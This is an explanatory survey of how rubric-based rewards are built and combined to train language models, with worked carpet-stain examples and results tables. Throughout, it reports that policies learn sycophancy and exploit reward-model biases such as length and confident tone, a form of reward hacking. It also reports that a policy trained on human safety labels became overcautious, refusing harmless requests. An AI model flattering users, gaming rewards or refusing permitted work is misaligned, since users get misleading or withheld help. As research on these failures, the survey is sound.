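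The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of right and wrong answers to knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic questions. In their view, a good reward model ranks a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All five reward models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

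It is defensible to mark down a right answer for a vague hedge like "I'm not entirely sure", which doesn't tell the reader where the doubt lies, but not to rank a confident mistake above that answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that such scoring gives the policy an incentive during training to replace hedged answers with confident-sounding ones, whatever its actual certainty.

A rubric can correct this only if its criteria distinguish kinds of doubt. "Expresses appropriate uncertainty" leaves the judge to work out how uncertain the matter is, and a judge who doesn't know will probably go by tone. A judge can check "Says that trials of this drug in children have given mixed results", but the rubric's writer has to know about the trials.

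### Warmth and agreement

Suppose a user shares their first short story and asks for an opinion. A warm response can praise the dialogue, explain kindly that the ending doesn't work, and suggest a way to fix it. A flattering response doesn't mention the problem with the ending. Both might satisfy a criterion such as "Is encouraging", so the rubric also needs a criterion that checks whether the response points out the story's main weakness.

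*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, a long public document on how Claude should behave, into a rubric of 329 criteria. The rubric has separate criteria for excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback. On a single scale from harsh to soft, the best response would lie in the middle, and no weight on that scale can reward the middle. With two criteria, a higher score on either always means more of that fault, so a developer can penalise both. A response to a plain factual question, which calls for no feedback, should lose nothing on either.

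A judge who sees only one response cannot always distinguish sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, from sincere agreement. Gaebler and colleagues remove the user's stated opinion from the prompt, generate new responses, and have the judge check whether the substance changes. If the model calls a business plan sound only when the user has said they love it, the agreement is sycophantic.

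Reward models have long favoured agreement with the user. Gaebler and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, and that training against preference models could sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy. To measure how much of this remains, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

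| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Ideally, the middle column would be 0% and the last column 100%. The DeBERTa model agreed with right and wrong users about equally often, so its errors may come less from a bias toward agreement than from sensitivity to any change in the prompt. AllenAI-Llama-8B seems much more biased toward agreement. It accepted nearly every correct suggestion, but also more than half of the wrong ones on questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion.

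*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tests the same tendency on prompts that contain a misconception. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the misconception, then scored them with public reward models. On a significant portion of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by finding and deleting a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponded to agreement. When this reduced agreement with users who were wrong, it also had drawbacks, such as reducing agreement with users who were right. This makes sense, since users are often right and a reward model that ignored their views would lose useful information.

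Gaebler and colleagues had more success with a rubric. They asked language models to rank responses by the constitution, then fitted a weight to each criterion so that the weighted sum reproduced the rankings. The fitted weights still rewarded sycophancy. Because sycophancy was a separate criterion, the researchers could see its weight and change it to a penalty. Models trained on the corrected reward were substantially less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of training.

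### Length and format

The best-known bias of reward models is a preference for long answers, which has partly reversed in recent models. Fein and colleagues collected a wrong and a right solution to each of a set of grade-school maths problems. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words and the right ones 171. They then had a language model pad the right solutions to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the right solution to the wrong one just as often after padding as before.

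The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions had their original lengths, but usually chose correctly when the right one was padded, because it was rewarding length. Padding a right solution made several of the newer models more likely to choose the wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

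Outside this experiment, longer responses may still receive higher rewards. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and reward was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalised padding on the maths problems. A positive correlation is compatible with that penalty because longer responses to varied prompts often contain more substance, whereas padding adds only words. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes other studies that support this reading, which found that part of the correlation reflects real content and that the relation between length and reward flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. A developer who removed the whole correlation would also penalise completeness.

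Reward models' biases toward length and agreement may not be separate problems either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Beigi et al., 2026) reports that responses exploiting one bias look nearly the same in a reward model's internal representations as responses exploiting the other. A policy trained to exploit one bias also exploited the other more. A rubric that limits length but has no criterion for sycophancy may therefore still let the policy earn the same undeserved reward through agreement.

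There is less evidence on formatting. Fein and colleagues measured whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models, but did not test lists, headings or bold type separately. They compared a response's probability under one language model with its probability under a panel of others, and correlated the difference with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models. A reward model can thus favour a familiar writing style, which may include formatting.

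These five reward models do not take a rubric as input, so the figures do not carry over directly to a judge scoring against a list of criteria. They are more relevant where a rubric only guides the labelling. For a judge with a list, the wording of each criterion matters most. "Uses headings and bullet points" rewards format for its own sake. K2's rubric favours compact lists where they make a response more efficient, and the network rubric penalises a bare list of failures, so neither rewards a list for its format alone.

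### When criteria conflict

A patient who asks for one line about ibuprofen cannot also get a full account of its risks. Under HealthBench's definition of instruction following, safety takes priority in that case. Most conflicts between criteria have no such rule, so the outcome depends on the criteria's weights.

Gaebler and colleagues measured one of these trade-offs on three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. They took the 89 criteria relevant to their prompts, raised the weight on fulfilling the user's request and left the other weights unchanged. For each prompt, they picked the response from a fixed pool that scored highest under the new weights, then trained the models to imitate those picks. As the weight rose, all three models became more helpful but also more harmful, probably because fulfilling some of the requests was itself harmful.

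Some other qualities barely affect each other. When the researchers changed the weights to make the models' political arguments more conservative, harmfulness hardly changed. They scored liberal and conservative argument as separate criteria, which also let them distinguish a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither. Both would fall in the middle of a single left-to-right scale.

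No experiment can determine how much harm is acceptable for a given amount of help. Gaebler and colleagues leave that decision to whoever builds the model, and their examples suggest that one answer would not suit every use. A tutoring assistant might put a student's learning ahead of giving the solution the student asked for. A model for trusted biologists in a controlled laboratory might give information that a general assistant should withhold. Gunjal and colleagues do set one priority, which is that factual correctness must outweigh secondary matters such as stylistic clarity.

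In practice, a model often decides how much each criterion counts. Gaebler and colleagues took their starting weights from language models' rankings, and the reward for sycophancy would have remained if nobody had looked for it. Moonshot could make some of K2's rubrics mandatory, but its report says that K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". When brevity and completeness conflict, K2's critic weighs them for that pair of responses, and may weigh them differently for the next.

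## Combining the criteria into one reward

When K2's critic weighs brevity against completeness, nobody can find out afterwards how much each one counted. A developer can instead set the balance in advance by giving each criterion a numerical weight and applying the weights in code.

### The weighted sum

Gunjal and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria that a response meets and divide by the total weight:

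$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $j$, 1 or 0. The division keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria has the same maximum reward as a prompt with seven. The team set the weights by label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

With those weights, a judge who makes no mistakes would score the two carpet responses like this:

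| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to blot the stain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Warns against bleach | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Says to test a hidden patch | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Is well organised | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Makes no false claim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

A's reward is 2.6/3.6, or 0.72, and B's is 2.7/3.6, or 0.75, so B wins even though its advice could shrink the carpet. The judge detected the false claim and the rubric has a criterion against it, so the fault lies in the weights. Both responses meet the first two criteria, but A gains only 0.9 for avoiding the false claim, while B gains 1.0 for the patch test and good organisation together.

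Any Pitfall weight above 1.0 reverses the result. At 1.5, the total weight is 4.2 and A wins by 0.76 to 0.64. If the developer later adds another Important criterion that only B meets, such as saying when to call a professional cleaner, B wins again by 0.69 to 0.65. This happens because enough minor merits can outweigh any fixed penalty in a plain sum.

For rubrics with negative weights, such as Tkachenko and colleagues', *RAR^2* (2026) gives this formula, with only the positive weights in the denominator:

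$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j \max(w_j, 0)}$$

If the last criterion becomes "Makes a false claim", with a weight of −0.9, A scores 1.7/2.7, or 0.63, and B still scores higher, at 1.8/2.7, or 0.67. The rewording subtracts 0.9 from every response's total, so it can't change the order of responses to the same prompt. But a blank response, which scored 0.25 under the first formula for making no false claims, now scores 0.

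The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, also raises any negative result to 0. A response with one serious fault and few merits can then score the same as a response with five serious faults, so training does not favour either.

### What GRPO does with a small gap

Suppose the policy writes only A and B for this prompt, equally often. Their mean score is 0.736 and the standard deviation is 0.014, so B's lead of 0.03 gives it a GRPO advantage of +1 and gives A an advantage of −1. The advantages would be the same if B had scored 1 and A had scored 0. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows more generally that when a prompt has two possible answers, the advantage depends on which answer has the higher reward and how often the policy already gives it, but not on the size of the gap. Moving the Pitfall weight from 0.9 to 1.1 therefore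 reverses the advantages, so training favours A as strongly as it previously favoured B.

Larger groups reduce the effect if the other responses have clearly different scores. If two responses scoring 0.40 and 0.20 are added, the advantages of B and A become about 1.0 and 0.9, so training makes both more likely, B by slightly more. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, would give the original pair advantages of only ±0.014.

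GRPO also cancels many of the weights. *CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training agents, shows that once the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, each criterion contributes its weight times the difference between the response's verdict and the share of the group that met it. If every response meets a criterion, or none does, that difference is zero, so only criteria on which the responses differ affect the direction of the policy update. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, got the same verdict for every response in a group.

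A criterion's influence also depends on the judge's confidence, which many methods use as the score instead of a plain yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the average score of responses that truly meet it minus the average score of those that don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain. Suppose the judge gives tidy responses 0.95 and untidy ones 0.05, but is poor at checking facts about wool and gives true responses 0.6 and false ones 0.4. Organisation, the Optional criterion, then has an influence of 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, which is more than the 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, of truth, the Pitfall criterion.

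Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, using true labels that a developer wouldn't normally have, but this made the rankings less accurate. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Rescaling hurt partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors. Limiting how far apart two responses can score on any one criterion worked better.

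### Vetoes and prerequisites

To prevent minor merits from making up for a serious failure, the developer can handle that failure outside the weighted sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) multiplies the sum by a gate that is either 0 or 1. The gate is 0 if the response fails one Essential criterion or only partly meets two.

This gate wouldn't separate the two carpet responses, because both say to blot, which is the only Essential criterion. The veto has to cover the Pitfall. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, cancels the credit from all the positive criteria when a Pitfall violation is confirmed. Under that rule, B would score 0 and A would score 0.63. *CARE* (2026) reserves its veto for criteria written specifically to stop reward hacking.

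Vetoes have two drawbacks. B now scores no better than an answer that recommends both hot water and bleach, so the policy gets no extra reward for moving from that answer to B. A single wrong verdict from the judge can also reduce a good response's reward to zero.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested whether a softer rule does better. They mark some criteria as prerequisites of others. When a prerequisite fails, the dependent criterion keeps 60% of its credit if the link is weak and 20% if it is strong. It keeps nothing if the failure makes the criterion irrelevant, as when a response gives no medical advice and so needs no medical caveat. In general, the dependent criterion's score is multiplied by

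$$q + (1-q)\,\lambda$$

where $q$ is the estimated probability that the prerequisite holds and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't.

Suppose the carpet rubric makes truth a strong prerequisite for the patch test and for organisation. B's credit for those two falls from 1.0 to 0.2, its total falls to 1.9, and A wins by 0.72 to 0.53. But if the judge is only half sure that the claim about hot water is false, B gets half the credit for truth and keeps 60% of its credit for the other two, so it scores 0.76 and beats A again. A soft rule gives partial credit when the judge is unsure, even if this favours the wrong response.

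The researchers trained the same models with each rule and averaged the results over tests of medicine, writing and law. Hard gating did slightly worse than no gating.

| Policy | Plain weighted sum | Hard gating | Soft prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Some researchers consider hard gates brittle because judges' verdicts are noisy. Hard gates are safer when a program gives the verdict, and Jia and colleagues use them for things that code can check, such as word counts and required formats.

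*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a smaller kind of veto. It sorts the criteria into groups, and a group earns its combined weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. The outcome depends on the grouping. If blotting and truth form one group, bleach and the patch test another, and organisation a third, A wins by 0.53 to 0.47. If truth and both warnings form one group, and blotting and organisation another, A scores 0 and B scores 0.36.

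### One overall score

A developer can also use a single rubric-guided rating from 1 to 10 as the reward, instead of a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues call the single rating implicit aggregation and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation did best in their experiments.

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, separately on about 20,000 medical and about 20,000 science prompts. For comparison, they trained the same model on a judge's direct 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, and on a rating against a reference answer. They also tested the untrained model and Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The rubric-guided overall rating beat direct rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26 points would count as 30%. The weighted sum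 also beat both off-the-shelf models, but the researchers found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune.

A smaller experiment compared sources of rubrics. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Synthetic rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
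| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Synthetic rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Direct rating improved by 7.8 points with a reference answer alone, 8.1 with a synthetic rubric alone, and 12.0 with a rubric written from a reference. All three rubric rows use the overall rating, so the table is evidence that rubrics help, but not that the weighted sum does.

GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly weak judge, produced both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores. A policy that had merely learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would also have improved on HealthBench. The GPQA result is less affected by this problem, because grading it mostly means matching a letter, but the gain was much smaller.

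Developers learn less about what went wrong from an overall rating than from separate scores for each criterion. In one dataset in *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, the judge had a recall of 0.70 for brevity but only 0.14 for verbosity, a difference that a single rating would have hidden.

Separate scores don't always bring a judge closer to human opinion, though. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o's rank correlation with human judgements was 0.54 using a holistic rubric and 0.17 using separate criteria. The paper attributes such differences partly to how complex the rubric is and partly to the rule for combining the criteria. One rule it used was so strict that disagreement on any single criterion could change the result.

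### Comparisons and preference pairs

Yes-or-no verdicts ignore degree. A's poor organisation costs the reader a few seconds, while B's false claim may cost a carpet, and each is simply a failed criterion. Jia and colleagues' comparative marks from −2 to 2 allow for degree. The final score is the weighted average of the marks $v_k$:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the judge compares B with A and gives B +2 for the patch test, +1 for organisation and −2 for truth. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, the total is 1.4 + 0.3 − 1.8 = −0.1, so A narrowly wins. B would have won with +2 for organisation. The judge writes new weights for each pair, so the same merit can count for more in one comparison than in another.

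Jia and colleagues pick one response at random from a group of 16 and compare the other 15 with it. This takes 15 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120.

Comparing the responses once on the whole rubric teaches the policy less about each criterion than comparing them on each criterion separately. In what it calls an informal analysis, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) estimates that with $K$ equally weighted criteria, one overall comparison carries about $1/K^2$ as much information about a given criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. For the five carpet criteria, that is about 1/25.

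*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also derives its DPO labels from a weighted average. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each response 25 times on every checklist item, out of 100. The researchers average the 25 scores for each item, then weight the items by importance, also out of 100.

DPO uses only the label, so it can turn a near-tie into a firm preference, as GRPO does with a group of two. The researchers' filter selects pairs that differ sharply on some item, so it would probably keep the carpet pair, which differs on three criteria even though the totals are almost equal. B would then be labelled the "chosen" response.

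On average the method worked well. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on instructions from a set of 130,000 real user requests and compared several sources of preference labels:

| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
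| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

Of the sources of feedback tested in the paper, only checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks. Three of these, IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench, test whether a response follows detailed instructions, which is what a checklist spells out. The other two measure how often a judge prefers the response on general requests. The Skywork reward model did better than checklists on both. Its lead was wide on AlpacaEval, and still 41.5 to 37.1 after correcting for length. The paper's title is too strong for that result. Checklists also took far more computation, about four days of judging on eight high-end processors, though using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit.

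### Weights learned from data

Gunjal and colleagues chose their four weights by hand. Gaebler and colleagues fitted theirs to a language model's rankings, and for two of their three models the resulting weighted sum agreed with established reward models about as often as those reward models agree with each other. A readable list of weights can therefore approximate an opaque reward model. It can also inherit the same biases, as the fitted weight on sycophancy shows.

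Other methods change the weights during training. In *CompoWorld*, a criterion's weight is proportional to $\lambda + (1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of current responses that meet it and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a criterion that 90% of responses meet gets a weight of 0.2, and one that only 10% meet gets 1.0. This shifts training towards the criteria the policy hasn't yet learned to meet. But the formula doesn't measure importance, so an unimportant criterion can get a high weight because few responses meet it.

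Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions correctly. The method assumes that each response has a single underlying quality $z$. Each criterion has a difficulty $b$, the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting it, and a discrimination $a$, which sets how steeply that chance rises with quality:

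$$P(\text{met}) = \Phi\big(a\,(z-b)\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the prompt and the criterion's text, and keeps learning from the judge's verdicts during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best fits a response's whole pattern of passes and failures, given that most responses are near average.

If two equally weighted criteria have difficulties of 0 and 2 and discriminations of 1, a weighted sum gives 0.5 both to a response that meets only the easier criterion and to one that meets only the harder. If qualities follow a standard normal distribution, the item-response reward is about 0.43 for the first response and 0.61 for the second, so GRPO has a difference to learn from.

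On Qwen3.5-4B, this reward raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points over the weighted sum, averaged across four datasets. On two other models, the differences were only −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. The more practical gain may be that fewer criteria need judging. The same network can pick out the most informative criteria, and judging only half of the criteria gave results within 0.1 points of the weighted sum over all of them. Responses were also shorter than with the weighted sum in every comparison.

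The single quality $z$ fits the carpet example poorly. The method treats truth and tidiness as signs of the same quality, but in this example the tidier and more complete response is the one with the false claim. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several qualities for rubrics with real trade-offs. They also stress that their parameters measure how much a verdict reveals about quality, whereas a rubric's points specify how much that verdict should count.

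### Rules added to a reward model

A rubric doesn't have to supply the whole reward. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, kept an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and added rules about how to refuse dangerous requests:

$$R = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i$$

$R_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score. Most of the $\phi_i$ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". Others combine several statements into a class, such as an ideal refusal.

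The weights have to suit the reward model, because a penalty of 1 means little if its scores differ by 10. The team therefore generated four responses of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts and fitted the weights by minimising a hinge loss over pairs:

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}}\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. If a reward model scored carpet response B 2 points above A, a weight of −3 on "makes a false claim" would put A ahead by 1. Fitting about 20 weights for each type of response takes minutes on a laptop. But the fit ensures this lead only for responses like those in the fitting data, and a high enough helpfulness score can still outweigh a broken rule.

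Human evaluators compared a policy trained this way with one trained on extra human safety labels and one trained for helpfulness alone.

| Training | Free of unsafe content | Did not refuse harmless requests | Combined (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human labels made the policy safe but overcautious, and the rules avoided most of that overcaution. The rules beat helpfulness-only training by just 1.3 points on the combined score. They also needed a capable judge, since OpenAI's largest model classified the statements with 94% accuracy and its smallest with 44%. People labelled 518 responses for the rules, and changing a rule didn't require relabelling thousands of comparisons.

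### Same criteria, different formulas

Recent experiments hold the criteria fixed and change only how they are combined. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, compares the weighted sum with an overall rating. After 200 training steps, the model trained on the weighted sum had the higher raw score on HealthBench Hard, 56.2 against 50.5, but its answers had grown to about twice the length. With a correction for length, it scored 3.8, while the model trained on the overall rating scored 31.9. The report suggests that a judge giving one rating stops raising it once extra points no longer improve the answer, while a weighted sum keeps rising with each further criterion the answer meets. The developers chose the overall rating.

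*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar comparison with Qwen3-4B. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, agreed by physicians, for whether the response makes the right decision for the user. These separate criteria were not used in training.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
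| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| All-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Changing the weights on the criteria did not help. Grouping the criteria or asking for one overall score recovered between a third and two-fifths of the lost appropriateness and also raised coverage, but neither change brought appropriateness close to the untrained model's level. In science, where the criteria require derivations and not just mentions, the same two changes recovered at most 3.2 points.

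Other evidence suggests that the exact weights matter less than the carpet example implies. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent benefit from more elaborate weights or from arranging the criteria in a hierarchy. That study tested evaluation, not training, where the policy can exploit a small error thousands of times. Gunjal and colleagues did test training, and their policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench with full rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% without the Pitfalls. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. They suspect that the Pitfalls had little effect because a language model wrote them and couldn't foresee the policy's real mistakes.

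An average over a thousand prompts can hide one or two serious failures. For most prompts, the better response probably wins under any sensible weights, and the exact weights matter only when a serious fault competes with several small merits. A developer concerned about those cases will probably gain more from a rule that stops small merits from adding up to outweigh a serious fault, such as a soft prerequisite, than from raising a weight from 0.9 to 1.5.

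## Where the criteria come from

A person or a language model has to write the criteria before a developer can weight them, and no set of weights can reward a quality that the rubric leaves out. The four usual sources of criteria differ in cost and in whose idea of quality shapes the policy.

| Source | Whose idea of quality | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | The experts' | Professional time for every prompt |
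| A language model given a reference answer | The answer's author's, plus the model's view of which parts matter | Good reference answers |
| A language model given only the prompt | The model's | A few model calls per prompt |
| Preference pairs | The raters', as a model reconstructs it | Labels, which often exist already, and training a rubric writer |

### Experts

Researchers usually measure other rubrics against those written by experts, who know things about their field that a general writer would miss. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) includes a HealthBench rubric for a message from someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit. Its criteria, written by physicians, cover the signs of obstructed labour, what to do if the umbilical cord comes out first, and how to work with the staff at the post while waiting for transport.

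Experts also write flawed criteria. One criterion in this rubric gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, while another deducts 10 for suggesting light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped the chemistry tasks from one professional benchmark because the experts' criteria were vague and required inconsistent levels of numerical precision.

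Experts also don't write answers that satisfy their own rubrics. Dhole had a small language model grade physicians' answers to HealthBench prompts against the physicians' rubrics, and the answers earned 37% of the points on average. The grader may have made some errors, but Tkachenko and colleagues also found that these answers scored poorly. A physician asked to list what a good answer contains probably lists more than they would tell a patient, and a policy trained on the list learns to include all of it.

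### Rubrics written by a language model

Dhole asked Qwen3-14B to act as the physician and write rubrics for 300 HealthBench prompts, to see what a model produces from the prompt alone. For the message about labour, it wrote ten sensible but general criteria, such as recommending an urgent transfer and listing danger signs. The criteria didn't mention the umbilical cord and left out most of the practical advice about waiting for transport.

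It also mistakenly gave negative points to five criteria that describe good behaviour, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". Under the experiment's scoring rule, a response loses points for meeting these criteria. The other five criteria are worth 17 points in total and these five deduct 17, so a response that met all ten would score 0. The mistake was probably common, because the physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own.

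Scores from the two sets of rubrics for the same answers had a rank correlation of 0.43. When Dhole also showed the model 20 rubrics that physicians had written for similar prompts, the correlation rose to 0.55. Using examples this way is cheaper than commissioning a rubric for every prompt, but experts still have to write the examples.

A model can also research a question before writing criteria for it. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the social media company Xiaohongshu, Fudan University and others, introduces DR-Rubric. The model searches for several rounds, collecting facts, constraints and common errors, then turns them into yes-or-no criteria with equal weights. 机器之心's *NeurIPS 2026｜小红书 × 复旦大学用DR-Rubric为开放式强化学习构建评分标准* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, gives the example of a question about how much sugar to eat each day. The model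 looks up the official advice and finds several definitions of sugar intake. It can then write a criterion for distinguishing them that it might have missed without searching.

With a reference answer, the model can take the facts from the answer and only has to decide which ones matter. Gunjal and colleagues wrote their medical and science rubrics this way. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, extended the approach to about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and general chat. Many later experiments train on their rubrics, which they produced in three stages:

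1. A model reads the prompt, a reference response and a list of principles for good criteria, for example that each one should test a single thing. It then drafts a rubric.
2. Several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, do the same, and a further call merges their drafts and removes duplicates and conflicts.
3. A model compares two excellent responses and adds harder criteria.

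The finished rubrics average more than 30 criteria for medical and writing prompts. They are hard to satisfy, and even Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the models the researchers trained, averaged about 0.6 out of 1.

To measure what each stage contributes, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on medical prompts with rubrics from successive versions of the process. With rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote without the extra steps, the policy scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Adding the reference response and principles raised the score to 63.8, merging raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. More than half of the improvement came from the reference response and principles. In another test, they kept Gunjal and colleagues' prompts and replaced only the rubrics, which raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1.

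Their best policy scored 69.3, while OpenAI's far larger GPT-5 scored 67.2. Before reinforcement learning, the team had trained the policy to imitate GPT-5.1's answers, keeping the highest-scoring of six for each prompt, so some of the result comes from copying a stronger model. On GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, the policy scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7.

### OpenRubrics: explaining a preference

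Developers already have large collections of preference pairs. If a model can work out why one response in each pair was preferred, nobody has to write new criteria or reference answers.

In OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues give a language model a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response is better, and ask it for criteria that separate the two. The model writes hard rules, which are requirements stated in the prompt, and principles, which are more general qualities. For example, when the prompt is to describe a character vividly in fewer than two paragraphs, the hard rules include the paragraph limit, and the principles include using original expressions and avoiding unnecessary elaboration.

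The same model then judges the pair again using the rubric but without the label. If it picks the wrong response, the researchers discard the rubric for that pair. When a prompt has several ranked responses, the model must also judge at least half of all the pairs correctly using the rubric.

The system has two models, a rubric writer and a judge. Both start from Qwen3-8B, and the researchers train them by imitation, using the surviving rubrics. The finished rubric writer does not receive the responses, so it has to predict which qualities will matter.

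The data comes from six public collections, and much of it does not record human choices. GPT-4 provided the ratings in UltraFeedback. For the science and medical prompts, the team generated responses with open models and ranked them with two reward models. For a collection about precise instructions, the chosen response was one that passed every programmed check.

Across ten sets of preference pairs, the trained rubric writer and judge picked the labelled winner 70.1% of the time. Accuracy was 57.7% for untrained Qwen3-8B, writing and applying its own rubrics, and 61.7% for the best earlier judge of similar size. A majority vote of five judgments raised the trained system's accuracy to 73.0%.

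### Rubric-ARM: training the writer and judge together

Training by imitation teaches the writer to produce text that looks like the surviving rubrics, whether or not it helps the judge. In Rubric-ARM, Xu and colleagues train for the judge's accuracy directly:

$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[o = o^*]\big]$$

Here $\theta_r$ and $\theta_j$ are the parameters of the writer and the judge, $o$ is the response the judge picks, and $o^*$ is the labelled winner. The expression in brackets is the writer's only reward, and it is 1 if $o$ matches $o^*$ and 0 otherwise.

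The researchers first train both models by imitation, as in OpenRubrics, and then alternate between them. They freeze the writer, store one rubric for each prompt and train the judge on those rubrics with GRPO. Then they freeze the judge and train the writer. If both changed at once, the reward would not show whether a wrong verdict came from a worse rubric or from a change in the judge. Training the judge first also matters, because an unreliable judge gives the writer noisy rewards. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%.

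The 74.8% is directly comparable with OpenRubrics' 70.1%, because Xu and colleagues used the same ten test sets and trained on the general part of the OpenRubrics data. Their system also did better on a creative writing test that neither system had trained on, but by a smaller margin (63.2% against 60.3%).

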